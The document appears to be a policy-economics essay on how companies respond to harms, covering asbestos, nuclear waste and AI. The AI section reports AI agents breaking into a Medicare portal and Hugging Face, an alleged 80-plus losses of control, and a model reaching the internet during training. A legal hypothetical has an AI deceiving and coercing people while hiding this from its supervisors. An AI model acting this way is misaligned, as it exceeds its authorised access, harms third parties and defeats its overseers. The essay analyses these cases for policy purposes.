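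Factories in the programme complied better with the law, and their measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no sign that they became less productive. She assigned the programme at random, so initial differences in management are unlikely to explain its effects, although well-managed factories did improve more. The trial was far too small to detect a change in deaths, and a committee cannot strengthen a weak building unless someone pays for the work.

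## Asbestos, nuclear waste and harms that appear decades later

People who breathe asbestos get no warning like the cracks that workers at Rana Plaza could see the day before the building fell. Asbestos can kill people forty years after they breathe it, and by then the managers who could have bought better ventilation have usually retired or died. If companies protect people mainly because victims can make them pay, we would expect them to do least to prevent harms that take this long to appear.

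### How asbestos causes disease

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fibres thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Immune cells cannot digest the longer fibres, so the tissue stays inflamed. Over the years, this inflammation can cause asbestosis, which is lung scarring severe enough to make breathing difficult. The same damage can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a tumour of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

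Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, give these approximate delays and dates for Britain:

| | Delay after exposure | Landmark medical report | Official recognition as an industrial disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 15 years or more | 1924 | 1931 |
| Lung cancer | 20 years or more | 1955 | 1985 |
| Mesothelioma | 30 years or more | 1960 | 1966 |

Official recognition took 30 years for lung cancer but only six for mesothelioma, although the victims did the same jobs. Much of the difference probably arose because mesothelioma is far easier to link to a patient's work. Asbestos is its only recognized occupational cause, whereas smoking causes most lung cancers.

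### What manufacturers knew and what workers heard

A British doctor diagnosed the first fatal case of asbestosis in 1899. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a 1918 American study reported changes in the X-rays of 15 people exposed to asbestos, and insurers in the United States and Canada soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers, who would have had to pay for the deaths, acted more than a decade before the British government did.

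In 1930, two government experts, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 British asbestos workers. They found asbestosis in 95 of them, including four out of five of those who had worked in the industry for twenty years. The government then made manufacturers extract dust from the dirtiest processes and pay for regular medical examinations.

The industry lobbied successfully to limit the medical scheme to certain areas of each factory. This excluded laggers, who fitted insulation, and about half the workforce at the Rochdale works of Turner & Newall, the leading British manufacturer. When Merewether found in 1932 that packers and storekeepers were also in danger, Turner & Newall proposed that the manufacturers meet to arrange "an organised line of resistance", and the manufacturers defeated his plan to include these workers.

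The government's Medical Board examined workers in the scheme and told many of them they were fit. By 1940 it had suspended only 139 people for asbestosis. Between 1932 and 1945, Florence Fairbourn, a weaver, received a dozen certificates recommending no action. She died in 1946, aged 36, of heart disease and asbestosis. Tweedale and Hansen found at least thirty Turner & Newall workers whom the Board had passed as fit or diagnosed with something else, but who turned out after death to have had asbestosis.

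The company was not solely to blame for this. Early asbestosis was hard to diagnose, and some workers who knew they had it stayed on because leaving usually meant lower pay. An economist might say those who stayed had accepted the risk, but a later company medical officer thought the examinations had given workers a false sense of security.

American workers were often told even less. In 1949, Kenneth Smith, a physician at Johns-Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, advised against telling men about damage that showed on their X-rays while they could still work. *Discovering 'Discovery'* (Tweedale, 2008) reports that in 1963 Smith, by then the company's chief physician, suggested buying a small shredder to destroy medical records that could support compensation claims.

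British companies also owned mines in South Africa, where the workers had far less political power. *Double Standards*, by McCulloch and Tweedale, found that the companies made little attempt there to use what they had learned about the disease in Britain.

### The Simpson letters

In September 1935, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether he would object to an article on dust control. The magazine had, at Simpson's request, published nothing on asbestosis. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer, that "the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. If an article did appear, he wanted it to use American data, which made the disease look milder than British data did.

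The Third Circuit's *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries* (1991) quotes these letters and describes how they survived. They were among some 6,000 papers that Simpson kept in a company vault. His son later moved the papers to an office closet, and the company's lawyers received them in 1977 because of a lawsuit. Some judges had refused to admit the letters, but the Third Circuit found no sign that anyone had forged or altered them. It ruled that jurors could decide how much the missing correspondence mattered.

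The letters are still open to interpretation. Simpson also wrote that the companies should say nothing until they had finished their own survey, and one judge thought he might only have wanted to wait for American results. Brown's preference for milder data makes that reading less likely. Neither man mentions the people who used finished asbestos products. The judge at the *Threadgill* trial said a jury could have believed that Johns-Manville did not know between 1942 and 1945 that shipyard workers were in danger.

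Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason for the secrecy. A judge who had read Simpson's papers concluded that the industry had played down the hazard in the 1930s because it feared encouraging claims, according to a 1978 press report carried by Common Dreams (2024). If he was right, liability gave companies a reason to make the harm harder to trace, much as experience rating can lead employers to fight claims.

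In October 1948, Keasbey & Mattison (1948), an American subsidiary of Turner & Newall, wrote to thank Brown for a report on asbestos experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York state and to accept an invitation to lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom. The companies had paid for the research and controlled its publication. They had the laboratory omit its findings of tumours in mice from the work it published in 1951.

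### Whether to trust papers found by lawyers

Lawyers copied most of these papers to win lawsuits. Chase Manhattan Bank sued Turner & Newall over asbestos in its New York skyscraper and reputedly spent $1 million searching the company's records. It lost in 1995, but one of its lawyers had sent copies to victims' groups, journalists and historians, according to Archives Hub. A powerful victim had thus paid for evidence that British workers could use in their own claims, although the bank had sued only to recover the cost of removing the asbestos.

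Tweedale spent more than three years reading the copies and thought the bank's lawyers had missed little. He was more troubled by gaps in the documents the company had handed over, which included hardly any papers from its chairmen.

Some of the historians also had financial ties to the dispute. Turner & Newall's lawyer recruited Peter Bartrip to write a history of the company, and Bartrip attacked Tweedale and other critics as biased. In a later book, funded by an insulation company, he argued that American manufacturers were largely blameless for failing to act on the environmental risks. He testified that his recent litigation work had earned him more than £250,000. Tweedale turned down offers of litigation work, but his research depended on documents that a company's opponent had collected.

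Doctors and governments published their findings at the time, so the main dates do not depend on anyone's choice of documents. The private letters are good evidence of what particular executives knew and wanted, but much weaker evidence of how a typical manufacturer behaved. A company that protected its workers would have faced fewer lawsuits and had less reason to open its files.

### Selikoff and the insulation workers

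Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, showed that the danger extended well beyond the factories. His team used union records to follow 632 insulation workers from the New York area who had been members at the end of 1942. By the end of 1962, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven deaths expected among similar American men. In a larger study of 17,800 insulation workers in the United States and Canada, 2,271 died of any cause from 1967 to 1976, compared with about 1,660 expected deaths.

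These men did much the same work as the laggers left out of the British medical scheme thirty years earlier. No employer had kept track of them, because insulation workers moved between building sites and shipyards. In this case, the victims' power made it possible to trace the harm, because their union kept membership lists.

Insulation workers could seldom sue their employers, who were covered by workers' compensation, but they could sue the manufacturers. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, sued several of them but died before the trial. His widow took over the case and won. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits the 1973 appeal ruling in her favour with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation.

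### What a death in 35 years costs today

A company compares a payment in the future with what the same money could earn if invested now. If it pays a share w of a harm H after t years, and money earns a yearly return r, the payment costs it

wH / (1 + r)^t

in today's money. One million dollars of harm in 35 years is therefore worth about $355,000 today at 3%, and about $94,000 at 7%.

Suppose a $200,000 dust filter would prevent this harm. A company that expected to pay for all of the harm would buy the filter at a discount rate of 3% but not at 7%. If it expected to pay only a fifth, the present value of its share would be $71,000 even at 3%, so it would not buy the filter.

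A manager who leaves after six years has even less reason to buy the filter. If she receives 1% of profits as a bonus, buying it reduces her bonus by $2,000, and the company doesn't pay the victims until 29 years after she leaves. She would care more if she owned shares and investors knew about the danger, because the share price would then fall immediately. But she can avoid that loss too by keeping the danger secret.

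Discounting does not have to leave the victims worse off. If the company invested $355,000 at 3%, it would have the full $1 million when they fell ill. But asbestos companies did not save for their victims in this way.

### Bankruptcy and the compensation trusts

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, 47 years after Brown's letter. It was still profitable, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected claims to total at least $2 billion. Its net worth of about $1.1 billion could cover at most 55% of that, so it was judgment-proof for the rest. Simpson had died in the 1950s, and the cost fell on the company's shareholders and insurers, and on victims who did not receive full compensation.

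The bankruptcy court set up a trust, which took over the claims and received cash, insurance money and a large share of the company's stock. It began paying claims in full in 1988 and ran short of money within about two years. In recent years it has paid roughly 5% of a claim's official value, or less than $20,000 for a typical mesothelioma case. People who fell ill early could get far more than people with the same exposure who fell ill later.

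Claimants often collect from several trusts, because they handled products from several companies. By 2011, GAO had counted 60 trusts, which had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim. Many of those claims were for milder conditions than cancer. The research organization RAND estimated that victims had kept about 42% of all the money spent on asbestos litigation up to 2002, and that the rest had gone to lawyers and administration.

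### Asbestos in 2026

The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. Tweedale and Hansen put Britain's toll at about 3,000 a year in the 1990s. The official estimate is now about 5,000, although Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

Estimates for the United States vary much more. A campaigner quoted in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* (Rodgers, 2026) gives a figure of 40,000 deaths a year, while death certificates record about 2,500 from mesothelioma. Most of the gap is lung cancers that researchers attribute to asbestos using statistical models, because nobody can tell which patients would have stayed well without exposure.

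About 70 countries have banned asbestos. Russia is the largest producer, and India and China are among the largest users, mainly for cement roofing and pipes. Brazil's Supreme Court banned asbestos in 2017, but mining for export continued. In *Health, Work, Invisibilities and Collective Resistance in an Asbestos-Exposed Territory*, a study of former workers in one Brazilian region, a man recalled hearing that chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, did no harm.

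The EPA tried to ban nearly all asbestos products in the United States in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban two years later. Among other objections, the court said the EPA should have discounted the lives saved from the date of injury, not the date of exposure. With a latency of 35 years and a discount rate of 3%, that change cuts the value of each life saved by almost two-thirds.

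In March 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still used. Some companies have up to 12 years to comply. In 2025 the agency considered rewriting the rule but dropped the plan that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

The ban survived its main court challenge on 19 November 2026, when the Fifth Circuit dismissed every petition in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because no petitioner had shown in time that the rule injured them. The industry groups had offered too little evidence about their members. The steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers but named none. A firefighters' union cited figures showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered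 this too conjectural, Gelman reports. People at risk of a disease that appears decades after exposure may therefore be unable to challenge a weak rule until they are ill, when a stronger rule would come too late to help them.

The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that another panel of the same court, which included one of the same judges, had recently struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA is late with a separate rule for that asbestos and now plans to propose one by June 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026).

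### Protecting people a million years from now

The asbestos companies neglected living victims, some of whom had unions, while American nuclear waste rules protect people who will not be born for thousands of generations. The elite-victim hypothesis would not predict that protection.

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to study for an underground repository. In 1992, it told the EPA to write a safety standard consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in 1995 that the highest radiation doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and that scientists could assess the site over about a million years.

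The EPA's first standard, in 2001, limited doses for only 10,000 years. Nevada and environmental groups sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cut-off in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* because it ignored the academy's advice. The revised standard of 2008 allows a yearly dose of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem after that, up to a million years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. To test compliance, engineers estimate the dose to an imaginary person who lives about 18 kilometres from the repository, eats like today's residents and drinks two litres of local well water a day.

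The EPA estimates that a radiation dose of 15 millirem a year carries an annual fatal cancer risk of about 8 in a million. That is about a fifth of the average American private-sector worker's risk of dying from an injury at work in 2019.

Discounting would make such protection almost worthless. At 3%, a trillion dollars of harm in 1,000 years is worth about 15 cents today, so a calculation like the FAA's for cargo pilots could never justify the standard. In 2008 the Department of Energy estimated that the whole disposal programme would cost $96 billion. Most of that would have been necessary even under a standard covering a much shorter period, so protecting the distant future added far less than $96 billion.

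### Why future people got a strict standard

Concern for future people cannot be the whole explanation, because they get less protection from other kinds of waste. Owners of hazardous waste landfills normally have to look after them for 30 years after closing them, although lead and arsenic never decay. The EPA's standard for the radioactive sand left by uranium mills requires protection for at least 200 years, and for up to 1,000 where that is reasonably achievable. There is far more of this sand than of spent fuel, and it is less radioactive, so cost explains part of the difference. Regulators also set long horizons for some non-nuclear waste. Companies that inject hazardous chemicals deep underground generally have to show that the chemicals will stay there for 10,000 years.

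Public dread helps explain why spent fuel gets more attention than landfills. When the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans what an underground nuclear waste repository brought to mind, the most common answers included danger, death and pollution. The academy's advice and a lawsuit led regulators to extend the standard from 10,000 years to a million. Dread does not explain that change, since few members of the public could have told the two standards apart.

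The people behind the lawsuit were alive and could vote. Nevada did not want the waste, and a stricter standard gave it another way to keep the repository out. In 1987, the other two candidate sites were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the House Speaker and majority leader, while Nevada had only two representatives in the House. Nevada's influence grew when its senator Harry Reid became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010, and Congress stopped funding it.

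The government's earlier treatment of nuclear waste also suggests that living opponents mattered. From the 1940s, it poured radioactive liquid into the ground at its plutonium factory in Hanford, Washington, and dozens of storage tanks there later leaked. Future people had as much at stake then as they did later, but secrecy kept the neighbours from objecting.

Nuclear waste standards can be strict even where the neighbours accept the site. In Finland, the municipality of Eurajoki agreed to host a repository, yet the country's rules limit the yearly dose to 10 millirem for several thousand years and restrict releases of radioactive material after that. Finnish regulators and engineers seem to have treated protecting future people as a duty.

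The nuclear standard is also evidence against a simple traceability explanation. A cancer caused by the waste in 50,000 years would look like any other cancer, and nobody could identify the victim in advance. The source, however, would be easy to identify, because all the waste would be in one mountain.

The way the United States paid for nuclear waste disposal made it easier to be generous. From 1983 to 2014, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal fund and generally passed the cost on to customers. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year paid about $10 a year toward the fund. Asbestos companies had far more to lose, because strict rules threatened their main product.

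The United States still has no repository for spent nuclear fuel. The fuel sits in pools of water and in steel and concrete casks, mostly at power plants, and it will endanger future people unless someone keeps looking after it.

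## Who has been harmed by AI systems and how developers responded

AI systems have already harmed living people, whereas spent reactor fuel mainly endangers people not yet born. Those harmed by AI fall into Perrow's classes of accident victims. Developers responded quickly to some of these harms and hardly at all to others. Comparing these cases gives a rough test of whether the victims' status, the traceability of the harm or the threat of legal action most affects how developers respond.

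### Workers, users, bystanders and future people

The people who label data are the nearest equivalent of Perrow's first-party victims. Developers need people to read and sort examples of vile text so that they can build filters that stop a chatbot from producing it. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given this work to a contractor, Sama, whose staff in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, and one man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions afterwards. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, though Sama said this had to cover all its costs and not only wages. As with the sale of old ships, there was a middleman between the victims and the company with the money, and OpenAI said Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health.

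Chatbot users are second parties. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. But it announced changes the day it was sued and introduced parental controls 34 days later.

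States have since sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of concealing serious risks, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Florida is also suing Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

Third parties include the neighbours of xAI's turbines in Memphis and organizations whose computers AI systems have entered without permission. Two such break-ins in 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

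Nobody can document an injury to a person not yet born, so the closest thing to a recorded harm is pollution that will outlast the people who cause it. Google reported that its greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 were 48% higher than in 2019, largely because of its data centers and suppliers. AI accounts for only part of that increase, but some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries.

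### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

Both break-ins involved OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers without a person approving each step. In June, an agent collecting Australian health statistics got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In July, agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

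| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents were active | 9–13 July | 18 June |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Australia's prime minister on 24 September |
| Delay before the public knew | 7 days | 98 days |
| Known harm | Agents opened five datasets | An agent read internal files, but apparently no patient records |
| What OpenAI did | Paused some training, brought in outside reviewers and published a report | Emailed the agency on 10 September and later admitted it had been too slow |
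| What officials did | 15 states demanded records, the EU asked questions and California sued | The government promised a regulator and compulsory reporting |

The dates for Hugging Face come from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that its models were responsible and later brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

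The Australian agency apparently had not noticed the breach, so it did not announce one. OpenAI had logged the Medicare incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but waited another 29 days to email the agency. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, before the email was sent, but OpenAI did not tell him about the incident at the meeting. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. When Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

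OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the Australian parliament that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. It had no legal duty to do so. Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The Australian government has now accepted every recommendation of a rapid review and plans to legislate in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the review made 18 recommendations, that OpenAI's agent had broken no current law, and that police had opened no investigation.

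The official response to the Hugging Face breach began sooner. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for information. But Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that Europe's AI law may not cover tests before a model's release.

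California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He called the hack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI replies that every major AI developer has found the same problem and that Bonta has singled the company out. No court has tested the allegations.

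California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so they would owe only $400,000 in total if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though other ways of counting could make the sum much larger. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Those orders would matter far more to the company than the fines alone.

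### Deepfakes and missing jobs

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. X blocked searches for her name within days, and Microsoft tightened restrictions on an image generator that people had reportedly used to make the images. By contrast, the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nude pictures that a classmate had made of her in 2023. Snapchat removed them soon after Senator Ted Cruz's office called.

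That contrast fits the elite-victim hypothesis well, though Swift's pictures also reached many more people. The hypothesis poorly explains what happened in Congress. After the Swift images, senators proposed a bill to let victims sue, but it died in the House. Cruz's bill, which Berry campaigned for, became law in May 2025 and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Like the sailors with Plimsoll, Berry had found a legislator to act for her.

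People who find deepfakes of themselves often cannot tell who made them or with which program. Grok, xAI's chatbot, was an exception because it posted its images publicly on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced a broader block on 14 January. California opened an investigation the same day, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already cut off access to Grok. It is therefore hard to tell whether xAI was responding to the victims, the publicity or the governments.

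Job losses are much harder to trace to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Critics point out that interest rates rose and a boom in software hiring ended around the time ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in exposed occupations and ruled out an average effect larger than about 2%, though an average could miss a fall in openings for beginners.

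Even if the American estimate is right, a graduate who does not get an interview cannot know whether AI was the reason, and has nobody to sue. Many economists would also object to treating the graduate's loss, though real, as an externality like pollution. New technology often lowers some people's wages while making products cheaper for others, and efficiency does not require its inventor to compensate the people whose wages fall.

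### When the harm also weakens the victims

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any sudden attack by an AI. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to treat people tolerably well. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments lose that reason. When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from angry workers and may do less to protect their jobs.

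If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm makes its victims less powerful. The miners' union could shut down a dangerous section because the owner needed the coal its members dug. If machines dug the coal, a strike would cost him nothing. The argument also depends on people losing their power as voters and property owners, which might not happen just because they lost their jobs.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a powerful AI seizing control. In an accumulative one, manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. No single developer would have caused such a collapse, just as no single factory causes a city's smog, so each developer's internalized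 share would be close to zero. Both arguments are about what could happen, and current events can't yet confirm or refute them.

### Status, traceability or the law

The public waited far longer to hear about the Medicare breach than the Hugging Face breach. The reason seems to be that the Hugging Face breach was easier to trace, since the company found the intruders itself and OpenAI could hardly keep the incident quiet. The victims' status does not explain the difference, because the national government affected by the Medicare breach is more powerful than Hugging Face.

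Tracing an incident to an AI system also depends on whether its developer looks for evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked its existing records of more than 140,000 test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems.

What followed each harm depended more on the victims' power than on how badly they were hurt. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, but his government could propose new laws in response. The Kenyan data labelers had suffered more, but several of them could only petition their parliament for an investigation.

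Legal exposure probably explains some of the changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI acted within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, more than four months after the death. However, most people learned about the case through the lawsuit, so embarrassment could have produced the same response. The law does not explain why OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, since it could have kept silent.

These few cases are the ones that reached the newspapers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A list of those organizations, with the dates OpenAI discovered each incident and told the victim, would allow a much better test. If large companies heard within days and small charities only after months, status or power would be a likely reason for the delay.

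### What a developer's own life adds

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of human extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They would die in such a catastrophe too, and unlike a factory owner, they could not protect their families by moving away. This seems to give them strong reason to be careful.

Suppose that a company can skip a precaution, and that doing so adds 0.1% to the chance that everyone dies. Its leader values her own life at $50 million, and the other lives are worth $1 million each, which is a low figure. Her own expected loss is

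0.001 × $50 million = $50,000,

while the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people is

0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion.

She therefore counts about one part in 160 million of the harm because her own life is at risk. If the precaution costs $100 million and she owns 1% of the company, it costs her $1 million and saves her $50,000. If she values the lives of three relatives as much as her own, the saving rises to only $200,000. If she considers herself alone, she would take the precaution only if it reduced the risk by more than 2 percentage points.

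Real people may be more frightened than this calculation suggests. A 0.2% chance of a son's death in battle changed some votes in Congress, although those legislators did not have to give up $1 million. The leader may also care about other people. If she values each dollar of their losses at just a thousandth of a cent, the $8 trillion counts as $80 million to her, and she takes the precaution. So a little concern for strangers would motivate her far more than fear for herself. But both motives depend on her believing in the risk, and a leader who wants to go ahead can easily persuade herself that the risk is smaller than it is.

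Competition weakens her incentive further. Suppose the danger comes from whichever company first builds a certain system, and there is a 90% chance a rival will build it if she does not. Holding back then reduces the risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, which is worth $5,000 to her and $800 billion to everyone else.

A leader's fear of dying may make her go faster. If she thinks her rival is careless and would create twice the risk she would, holding back raises the danger from 0.1% to 0.18%, so her wish to live gives her a reason to win the race. Several leaders can reason this way at once, each convinced that the others are careless.

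An agreement to slow down together changes the result if the leaders think the total danger is large. Suppose one of them believes the race has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a joint slowdown would halve that chance. The reduction is worth $2.5 million to her, so she would accept a personal cost of $1 million to get it. Being at risk themselves can therefore lead developers to support limits on everyone, though it does little to make any of them stop alone.

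### The employees' letter and the training pauses

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement does not ask for a pause.

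A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir (2026) posted that day lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026). Many signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Some of the 70 public comments support the idea that developers fear for themselves. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that AI "could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". An anonymous colleague wanted a world in which their children were not wiped out. But far more comments are about racing. For example, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does".

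Given the arithmetic, one would expect such a letter from frightened people in a race. It is weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for safety, because signing requires little of them and the request is for tools that may never be used. Still, staff of companies that profit from speed were asking for something that could reduce those profits, which railroad managers seldom did. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to go further and coordinate the pace of development themselves.

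The training pauses are stronger counter-evidence, since OpenAI gave up some progress without waiting for an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI says it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

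The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. The company then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, which had separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified the company's repairs when it announced on 23 October that training had resumed.

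So restraint was possible despite competition. But 11 days is 3% of a year, and a company can give up that much time without losing to its competitors. OpenAI had other reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers.

The timing suggests that Altman's own exposure to a catastrophe was not the main cause of the pauses. He had signed the statement about extinction more than three years earlier, when he was in no less danger, but the pauses came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked a company that could identify them. Similarly, the FAA moved the helicopters at Reagan National only after a crash.

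## Ways to make AI developers bear more of the risk

A law or an insurance contract could make developers bear more of the harm their systems cause, which would give them a reason to be careful before anyone is harmed. Other proposals would give the people at risk, or someone acting for them, a say in what developers do.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

In the United States, a person injured by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts apply this test too narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but never whether he needed such a large car. In an AI case, they would ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. Weil wants courts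 to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Strict liability does not help with the largest harms, because a developer cannot pay for them (lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof"). Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. If a system does limited harm but could easily have done much more, the court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

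Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

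0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. Without the punitive damages, the company would pay about 0.5% of the expected harm.

The sum is right only if every release this dangerous ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion.

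The scheme therefore depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company can insure. If a company can insure at most $10 billion, they can cover $10 trillion in harm, but with only ten near misses per catastrophe they can cover just $100 billion. Covering human extinction would require 800,000 near misses, even at the low value of $1 million per life.

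Developers might also prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe less likely. To avoid this, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil would limit punitive damages to cases where the precautions that could have prevented the injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A company that might owe $2 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it, as the asbestos manufacturers hid what they knew.

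### Can courts do this?

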